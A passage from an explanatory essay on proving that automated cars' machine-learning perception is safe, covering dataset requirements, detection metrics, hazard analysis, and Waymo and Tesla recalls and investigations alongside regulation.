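| Clear view | 95% | 0.001% | 0.00095% |
| Heavy rain | 4% | 0.01% | 0.0004% |
| Partly hidden sign | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |

The total is about 0.101%, roughly 50 times the permitted 0.002%. Almost all of it comes from partly hidden signs, so doubling the number of rainy images would barely reduce it.

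This method supplies a step that many safety cases lack. Salay and colleagues cite a template with one sample claim about crashes per million miles and another that a detector finds traffic lights in 87% of images, but no argument connecting the two. Their method depends on a complete list of dangerous scenarios. They suggest using a US list that covers 99.4% of reported crashes involving light vehicles and treating the other 0.6% as the remainder. This assumes that automated cars crash in the same kinds of situations as human drivers, but a car that brakes for an advertising board may crash in different ones.

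### What an average precision of 0.90 leaves open

The BSI example replaces the three safety requirements on the detector with a single score, mean average precision. If a detector makes no false detections, its average precision for one class equals the share of objects it finds.

Suppose a test contains 1,000 stop signs, 50 of them in dense fog. A detector that misses every sign in fog but finds the other 950, with no false detections, has an average precision of 0.95, above the required 0.90. Hawkins's second machine-learning requirement is that the score must hold across all the listed conditions. This can exclude the detector only if engineers score each condition separately instead of reporting one score for all the conditions together.

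A score of 0.90 is also too low to guarantee detection in 95% of frames. If all the signs in a test are within 80 metres, a detector that finds 90% of them with no false detections meets the machine-learning requirement but not the safety requirement it is meant to represent.

The score is also a poor substitute for the position requirement. Suppose a stop sign is 0.75 metres wide and 40 metres away, and the camera has a focal length of 720 pixels, so the sign is 13.5 pixels wide in the image. A box with the same centre but only 9.5 pixels wide would overlap with the true box by about 50%, which is enough to count as correct under a common rule. If the car estimated distance from the size of the box alone, it would place the sign 57 metres away. Keeping the error below 1.2 metres would require an overlap of about 94%.

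Hawkins proposes checking this link by showing that boxes which fail the overlap rule also violate the 1.2-metre limit. For safety, engineers need to show the converse, that boxes which violate the limit always fail the overlap rule. Otherwise a box that violates the limit can still count as a correct detection. Paterson and colleagues describe the check in the same direction as Hawkins.

### Hazard analysis for datasets

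Developers need a way to find data faults before they can write requirements that address them. Abbaspour and colleagues adapt four established safety analysis methods to datasets.

| Method | How it works | Data example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard and operability study (HAZOP) | Experts apply guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to the dataset | "No" prompts them to notice that images of pedestrians at night are missing |
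| Fault tree analysis | Engineers start with a hazard and work back to its possible causes | They trace an undetected pedestrian to a lack of pedestrian examples |
| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | Engineers start with each possible fault and work forward to its effects | They ask what a labelling error would do to the system |
| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Engineers look for unsafe actions that arise from interactions between parts of a system | They consider how a shift in the data could make the model fail |

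These methods find different faults. In the stop-sign example, a HAZOP team could use the guide word "less" to notice the shortage of rainy images, and "wrong" to consider boxes that leave out the hidden part of a sign. A team doing an FMEA might rate light fog and a partly hidden sign as minor problems individually and miss the danger of the two together. Abbaspour and colleagues cite missed interactions as a limitation of FMEA. A fault tree can include the combination, but only after somebody has identified the hazard.

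All four methods depend on what experts think to ask. Abbaspour and colleagues compare the methods' strengths and limitations but do not measure how many real data faults each one finds. Researchers could test this by hiding known faults in a dataset, giving it to several teams using different methods, and counting how many faults each team finds.

### Whether image counts are safety evidence

An analysis often leads to a requirement for a minimum number of images. Abbaspour and colleagues give examples of at least 2,200 frames for a real-world test set and at least 10,000 fully annotated images for training and validation. In their test cases, a dataset with 11,000 annotated images passes the second requirement, one with 9,000 fails, and one with 11,000 images of which only 9,500 are annotated also fails.

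The last case is useful because it shows that 1,500 images were not annotated. The count is weak evidence of safety, however. A camera recording ten frames a second produces 2,200 frames in less than four minutes and 10,000 in less than 17 minutes, and all of them could come from one sunny street. A varied set of 9,999 images would still fail the requirement.

Abbaspour and colleagues say reviewers should check that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the ODD, but do not calculate the number. A developer could derive a count from the failure rate the car can tolerate. By the rule of three, 2,200 independent test frames without a miss would show with 95% confidence that the miss rate was below about 0.14% in the conditions sampled. Such a count is safety evidence if the frames are independent and the conditions match those on the road. It would not measure how often the detector misses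 the same sign in every frame.

Another example requirement limits the annotated pedestrians to those who are no more than 70% hidden. This makes labelling more consistent, but someone stepping out from behind a parked van may be 80% hidden, and the dataset would then provide no evidence about detecting that person. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to report such limits to the engineers responsible for the wider system, who would have to deal with the danger in another way, for example by making the car slow down beside parked vans.

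### A function that nobody can fully specify

The safety researcher Simon Burton has raised two deeper objections to arguments based on data. One concerns the *semantic gap*, the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification contains. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) attributes this gap to the complexity of the system and its surroundings, and to the transfer of decisions from people to machines.

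The gap is small for a stop sign because regulations define the sign's shape and meaning. It is much larger for a pedestrian, which Salay and Czarnecki could specify only in part. Burton points out that "detect a pedestrian in the road" also does not specify how far away or how hidden the person may be, or how many misclassifications in a row the car can tolerate. The stop-sign example is therefore weak evidence that the same method will work for pedestrians.

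The gap can be even larger for driving decisions. People may expect a car to yield equally to everyone, but a dataset of ordinary driving could satisfy all nine ISO/PAS 8800 properties and still train the car to yield less often to Black pedestrians.

Burton's other objection is the "specification paradox", a term Burton (2023) uses in *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning*, a seminar based on the article with Herd. Engineers use machine learning for behaviour they cannot fully specify, yet to argue that the result is safe, they must define the conditions under which it is safe. A test on data from the same source as the training data can confirm that the model learned the examples, but not that the examples include everything people intended.

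The mathematics has a similar difficulty. Burton expresses the safety requirement as a guarantee G that the model must meet whenever certain assumptions A about its surroundings hold. Since perfection is impossible, the model only has to meet the guarantee often enough:

P(G holds given that A holds) ≥ acceptance limit

This probability depends on how often each possible input occurs in the ODD, which nobody fully knows for road traffic. Developers have to infer it from a finite number of tests, and Burton calls the remaining step a "leap of faith".

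### Making the leap smaller

Burton proposes making that step as small as possible by combining four kinds of evidence: direct measurements of failure, tests for particular weaknesses, measures that catch errors while the car is driving, and measures taken during design. For a stop-sign detector, these might be its miss rate on the road, a test with dirty signs, a comparison with a map, and a balanced training set.

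Different evidence helps most if it doesn't share the same faults. Suppose the camera misses 4% of stop signs altogether, as in the earlier calculation, and a digital map lacks 1% of them. If these errors are independent, the car misses:

4% × 1% = 0.04% of signs

This is a hundred times better than the camera alone, but still 20 times the permitted 0.002%. To meet that limit, the map could lack no more than 0.05% of signs. The camera's and the map's errors also may not be independent, since a temporary sign at roadworks could be missing from the map and look unusual to the camera.

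Burton also recommends repeating the cycle of analysis, testing and improvement until the argument is convincing. Each cycle may need new verification data, because repeated scoring on the same data leaks information about the test. If the argument never becomes convincing, developers can relax the requirements on the model. Burton suggests requiring it to detect all obstacles, human or not, which avoids some of the difficulty of defining a pedestrian.

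The remaining doubt should be explicit. Burton and Herd use the term *assurance uncertainty* for a lack of confidence in the completeness or validity of the argument. They recommend marking three kinds of assertion that need their own justification. In the stop-sign example, these could be:

| Assertion | Example | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The context is right | The six listed features include everything that matters | Snow is not on the list |
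| The evidence is sound | Results in synthetic rain also apply to real rain | The generator may leave out drops on the lens |
| The inference is valid | An average precision of 0.90 satisfies the safety requirements | The detector could miss 10% of signs |

More images from the same source would reduce only the statistical uncertainty in the score and leave all of these doubts in place. That uncertainty can be significant. If a detector finds 380 of 400 independent stop signs, its measured rate is 95%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 92.4% to 96.7%. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, found in experiments that single figures for common metrics tend to overestimate a model's performance. They propose calculating probable limits instead. A cautious developer would require the lower limit, not just the measured rate, to be at least 95%.

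A list of specific doubts is less convenient than a single confidence score for the whole argument, but it gives an assessor more to investigate. Burton and Herd note that the methods for combining doubts into one score need reliable confidence values for the separate parts of the argument, and that these values can themselves be matters of judgement.

These replies make the argument more honest and can make it stronger, but they do not remove the specification paradox. Burton accepts that machine learning can be safe enough for some tasks, depending on their complexity. A simple statistical model that estimates a quantity inside the car is much easier to assure than a deep network that predicts what pedestrians will do.

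### No criterion for causes

None of the four AMLAS criteria, the nine ISO/PAS 8800 properties or the five data requirements in the BSI example directly covers whether a model has learned causes. Suppose every stop sign in a dataset stands beside a painted stop line, and a detector relies partly on the line. The images can be relevant, accurately labelled, balanced and complete for all six listed features. They can also be representative, because most real stop signs stand beside a line. The detector could still miss a temporary sign at roadworks, where there is no line.

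The wider literature does mention spurious correlations. Abbaspour and colleagues list them among the challenges for verification and validation, as a source of unpredictable errors. They also describe leakage as a spurious relationship, but separating the training and test sets would not remove a correlation present in both. They mention Alpamayo's Chain of Causation annotations, but these do not test what a model has learned. Burton's sample analysis of a pedestrian detector lists spurious correlations as a cause of false detections. It does not list them as a cause of missed pedestrians, although they can be, as in the example of the person away from a crossing.

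The verification requirements in ISO/PAS 8800 come closest to addressing mistaken causes. According to Hawkins, developers must provide evidence to support confidence that the AI system has no unintended functions or properties. Reliance on a stop line could reasonably count as one, but a developer who never suspected this reliance could satisfy all the data criteria without testing for it.

Developers can add such a test within the existing framework. They could include the stop line among the listed features, with the levels "present", "worn" and "absent", and collect images of each. They could also require that removing the line from the images lower the detection rate by no more than one percentage point. This requirement applies to the model, so they would have to repeat the test after each retraining, even if the data had not changed.

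## Deploying a car with known gaps in its data

No developer can show that a driving model's data cover every condition and contain no misleading cues, so an assurance case cannot rest on the data alone. A developer can make the narrower claim that the car keeps the risk from the remaining faults acceptably low when it is used under stated restrictions and with other safeguards.

Developers can estimate the risk that a known gap poses on each journey by multiplying the chance that the car meets the condition, the chance that its model then fails, and the chance that the failure causes harm, much as Salay and colleagues do for perception errors. If a car meets heavy snow on one journey in 1,000, its perception model fails dangerously on 20% of those journeys, and 10% of the failures cause harm, the risk is one in 50,000 journeys. Training on more images of snow would reduce the 20% failure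 rate. Suspending the service when snow is forecast might avoid 95% of the snowy journeys, which would reduce the risk to one in a million without changing the model.

The table shows how far the main safeguards help with each of the three data faults.

| Safeguard | Incomplete data | Biased data | Mistaken causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower ODD | Helps if the gap is known | Helps if the car stays in well-recorded conditions; leaves copied habits | Little help unless engineers know where the cue fails |
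| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | Helps if the missing condition looks different | May flag rare scenes; leaves copied habits | Little help, because the scene often looks familiar |
| Sensors that fail differently | Help if one still works in the missing condition | Help if their training data have different biases | Help if they don't share the misleading cue |
| Remote help | Helps if the car asks | Helps if the car asks | No help when the model is confidently wrong |
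| Staged release and field monitoring | Find gaps that the cars meet often | Find biases that somebody measures | Find cues that fail often |

### Keeping cars off flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might be unable to cross, slowed down and drove on. The Next Web (2026) reports no injuries.

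Waymo narrowed its ODD the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. It then recalled all 3,791 of its driverless vehicles. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall report in May, and NHTSA required an amended report describing that remedy.

The car detected the water but responded wrongly, so this event is poor evidence of a gap in the perception data. Waymo didn't explain in its filing whether a learned policy or a written rule determined the response.

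Waymo used the same safeguard after 13 incidents in construction zones around Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). It took its cars off freeways while engineers looked for the causes. Waymo (2026) says it began updating the software on 16 June and returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

Restricting where a car drives can also prevent the developer from collecting the data it lacks. While the cars avoid flooded roads, the fleet collects no data on them, so the developer has to get examples from a closed track, a simulator or supervised driving before lifting the restriction. Some conditions are harder to exclude than flooded roads or freeways. A city service cannot avoid wheelchair users at night unless it stops running at night.

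### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Restrictions work only for gaps that someone has identified. For other gaps, developers can add software that checks whether the current scene resembles the training data. One method measures how far an image lies from the training images in the network's internal representation, as Schmidt and colleagues did for corner cases, and raises an alarm when the distance is too large. Developers set the threshold using images that resemble the training data but were not part of it, based on how many false alarms they will accept. Another method trains several networks separately and raises an alarm when their outputs disagree.

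False alarms are a serious problem because unfamiliar scenes are rare. Suppose a car checks one scene a second and meets one unfamiliar scene in 100 hours. Suppose also that its detector catches 90% of unfamiliar scenes and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of familiar ones. In 100 hours it checks 360,000 scenes and raises about 360 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 400 is real. A car that stopped for every alarm would stop unnecessarily about every 17 minutes. Developers can raise the alarm threshold, but then the detector will miss more unfamiliar scenes. They can also choose a milder response, such as slowing down and leaving a larger gap.

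Neither method is likely to expose a mistaken cause. In the earlier example, where a network misses a person away from a crossing, the street and the person may both resemble the training images. Several networks trained on the same recordings may all rely on the crossing's stripes, and so give the same wrong output, that nobody is there. Copied habits are even less likely to trigger an alarm, because the data contains many situations in which drivers routinely fail to yield.

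### Tesla's cameras in glare and fog

A detector can also check whether a sensor is still working well. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), relies on cameras and requires a driver to supervise. In mid-2021 Tesla began removing radar from its system, and it introduced software meant to detect degraded camera images.

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's FSD software in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not warn the driver until just before impact. In several, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

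Tesla reported the fatal crash on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began work on an improved detector the next day. Its own analysis found that the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes this as the step that typically precedes a recall. The latest published step is a letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), in which NHTSA asks Tesla which visibility conditions the system cannot recognise, and how much time passes from the first sign of an obstruction to its recognition, and from recognition to the warning.

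These documents do not establish that poor training data caused the crashes. A network trained on too few images with glare could fail to recognise a car that is still partly visible. But if glare has completely hidden the car in the image, more training cannot help the network detect it. Engineers could distinguish between these explanations by checking whether people, or a network trained on many more images with glare, can find the vehicle ahead in the crash recordings.

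Radar would be useful in either case because sun glare does not affect it and fog affects it much less than it affects a camera. NHTSA has asked for the material behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", but Tesla's conclusion cannot be inferred from the title. An extra sensor helps less when the car has to interpret a signal. For example, lidar can measure the shape of a school bus's stop arm but cannot detect whether the lights are flashing red.

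### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do this in Austin, both before and after a software fix.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo's new software release changes how its cars predict what other road users intend |
| 22 September 2025 | First known case of the resulting fault |
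| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens an investigation after video of a Waymo car passing a bus in Atlanta |
| 5–17 November 2025 | Waymo installs a fix |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a bus in Austin after wrong advice from a remote worker |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles |

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains how the fault worked. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. After the August change, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on. The fix made staying stopped for the bus take priority over moving out of its way. Waymo knew of 12 citations but no collisions related to the fault.

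Austin's school district counted more violations than that. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), a November email from NHTSA to Waymo, cited 19 documented by the district. By mid-January the total was 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In a memo of 20 November, the district said five had occurred since Waymo told it on 5 November that updates were in place, although some of those cars may not yet have had the fix. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test with two cars, then recorded two or three more violations. The district asked Waymo to stop operating when children use the buses, but Waymo declined.

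The violation on 12 January involved a different kind of failure. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped for the bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

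Remote help is limited both by the workers' accuracy and by whether the car requests help. Suppose a car would misjudge 1,000 stopped buses on its own. It requests help with 900 of them, and the workers answer 98% of those requests correctly. The car still gets 118 wrong, 100 because it never requested help and 18 because of bad advice, and better training for the workers could prevent only those 18.

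NHTSA opened the recall query because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA will use the query to assess the remedy and determine what caused the later incidents. The query is not a finding that the remedy failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the total number of incidents is confidential, and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

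Most of the violations happened after the fix, but they didn't necessarily become more frequent, because the faulty software was in wide use for about two months and the cars had much longer to accumulate incidents afterwards. Calculating a rate would require the number of stopped buses that the cars met. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo to supply this number for every car. Without it, we can't tell whether the fix reduced the violations, only that it didn't end them.

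### Whether training data caused the violations

The published documents neither show that training data caused the violations nor rule it out. Waymo's recall report attributes the first group to a change in its prediction method, but does not specify whether the change involved new data, a new network or ordinary code. A predictor trained on unrepresentative recordings could have mispredicted what stopped buses would do next. A badly chosen priority between two rules could produce the same behaviour, and Waymo's description of the fix fits this explanation somewhat better.

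Other incidents may have had other causes. *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* reports that, according to Waymo, the car in the Atlanta case could not see the bus's lights or stop sign. In the 12 January incident, a person answered the car's query incorrectly, although the query suggests that the car's own perception was uncertain.

FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* quotes Waymo as saying it had worked with the district to collect data on different light patterns and conditions. This could mean that its training data lacked some patterns, but developers also collect such recordings for testing. NHTSA did not explicitly ask for training data in any of the twelve requests in its December 2025 letter, although one covers how Waymo detects and classifies stopped buses. The NTSB has not yet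 determined a probable cause.

The cars' logs would be better evidence, because they could show whether each car had recognised the bus and its signals. If it had not, engineers could retrain the same network with more examples of those signals and test it on the recordings of the cars approaching the bus. If the retrained network recognised the signals more reliably, that would suggest a gap in the original training data. If the car had recognised the signals but driven on, investigators would have to look at prediction and planning instead.

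### Releasing software in stages

Developers can limit the damage from an unknown fault by installing new software on a few cars first and monitoring them before updating the rest. The chance of finding the fault this way depends on how often those cars encounter the situation that triggers it.

Suppose a fault makes a car pass one in every 500 stopped school buses. By the rule of three, observers need about 1,500 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. If 100 cars each meet two stopped buses per school day, that takes eight school days. For a fault that occurs once in 100,000 encounters, the same 100 cars would need 1,500 school days, and a fleet of 3,000 would need 50. Cars that receive the software in July might meet no school buses until classes resume.

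Waymo's August release reached most of its fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on 22 September. Waymo found that incident through its own monitoring, although the incident led to no citation. Engineers identified the cause in October and began installing the fix on 5 November, 44 days after the incident. So the early stage of the release did not expose the fault, but monitoring helped Waymo find it before any collision.

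Waymo had a separate check on its cars because the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. These cameras recorded violations whether or not the cars' software had recognised the bus.

Monitoring data can have the same faults as training data. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labels had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes that this may have led to under-reporting. Monitoring only crashes would also miss many habits copied from human drivers. For example, a car could yield less often to Black pedestrians for years without hitting anyone.

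### What the crash record can establish

Waymo's overall crash record is much better than its record with school buses might suggest. The independent study of about 50 million miles described earlier found 1.28 crashes per million miles, or about 64 crashes in total, compared with 4.06 per million miles for human drivers. If crashes occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for Waymo's rate is about 0.99 to 1.63 per million miles, which is 60% to 76% below the human rate if that rate is treated as exact. In a statement to FOX 7, Waymo claimed 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, a reduction of about 92%.

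Koopman, who in 2018 objected to relying on mileage, has also objected to comparisons of this kind for several reasons, including that the software keeps changing. Waymo's recall supports this objection. The school-bus fault appeared only with the August 2025 release, so millions of earlier miles could not have revealed it. Crash rates after the release would not have revealed it either, because none of the violations in the recall caused a collision.

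Another objection is that a fleet's overall crash rate can hide a higher rate in a new city. Suppose a fleet drives 198 million miles in familiar cities at 1.28 crashes per million miles and two million in a new city at the human rate of 4.06. The overall rate rises only to 1.31, although the fleet is no safer than human drivers in the new city. A developer would have to report the new city separately, and the interval around that city's rate would be wide for the first few million miles.

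The human baseline is also uncertain. Human drivers do not report every minor crash, which makes them look safer than they are. But the average includes drunk drivers, so it is easier to beat than the record of sober, attentive drivers. Errors in the baseline might shrink Waymo's advantage, but they would have to be very large to remove it. In the independent study, the human rate would have to be overstated by a factor of about 2.5 for the true rate to equal the upper limit of Waymo's interval.

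Waymo's record of illegally passing school buses can look different when compared with that of human drivers. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, nearly all by human drivers, against 24 by Waymo cars in about five months. Human drivers often break this rule too, but judging which kind of driver is safer would also require the number of buses each one met.

Deaths are still too rare for a confident comparison with human drivers. At the US rate for 2025, crashes involving human drivers would cause about 2.2 deaths over 200 million miles. A fleet no safer than average would have an 11% chance of no deaths over that distance. Serious injuries provide evidence sooner, but their causes can differ from those of deaths. NHTSA is separately investigating a crash in which a Waymo car struck and injured a child near a school (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a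 school*, 2026).

Waymo's evidence can establish that its cars have had far fewer crashes of common kinds than human drivers on the roads where they mostly drive. Koopman's objections limit how far that result extends to the next software release, a new city or a rare type of event, so an assurance case needs separate evidence for those. The objections don't refute the result itself or show that human drivers are safer.

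### What regulators require

Most regulators ask for an argument that the car is safe and for reports once it is in use. Few set rules for training data. The UN regulation adopted in June 2026 was not yet in force in early December, because countries have six months to object after the UN notifies them. The United States and China do not belong to the 1958 agreement under which the UN issues such regulations, so the regulation will not bind them directly.

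The European Union has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Regulation 2022/1426 requires manufacturers to show that the driving system is free of unreasonable risk in its ODD, and to report on its safety in service. The EU's AI Act is more explicit about data: Article 10 requires the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. This article does not apply directly to vehicles covered by EU type-approval law, but the European Commission must take its requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

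Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a stricter baseline than the average driver. The Act does not specify what training data must contain. It became law in May 2024, and the government announced in 2025 that it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

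The United States does not require federal approval before a car is sold. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and those standards do not cover training data. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla certified the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, and began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day to examine the process and technical data behind the certification. NHTSA's strongest powers apply after deployment. It requires reports of certain crashes, and it can demand documents and seek a recall. A company that fails to answer an information request can face a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

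China combines approval with restrictions on where a car may drive. In November 2023, four ministries set up a pilot scheme that requires tests in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads, and evidence that the manufacturer can manage safety. In December 2025, the industry ministry approved two models that can drive themselves under certain conditions. One may do so on specified roads in Beijing at up to 80 km/h, and the other in congested traffic in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h.
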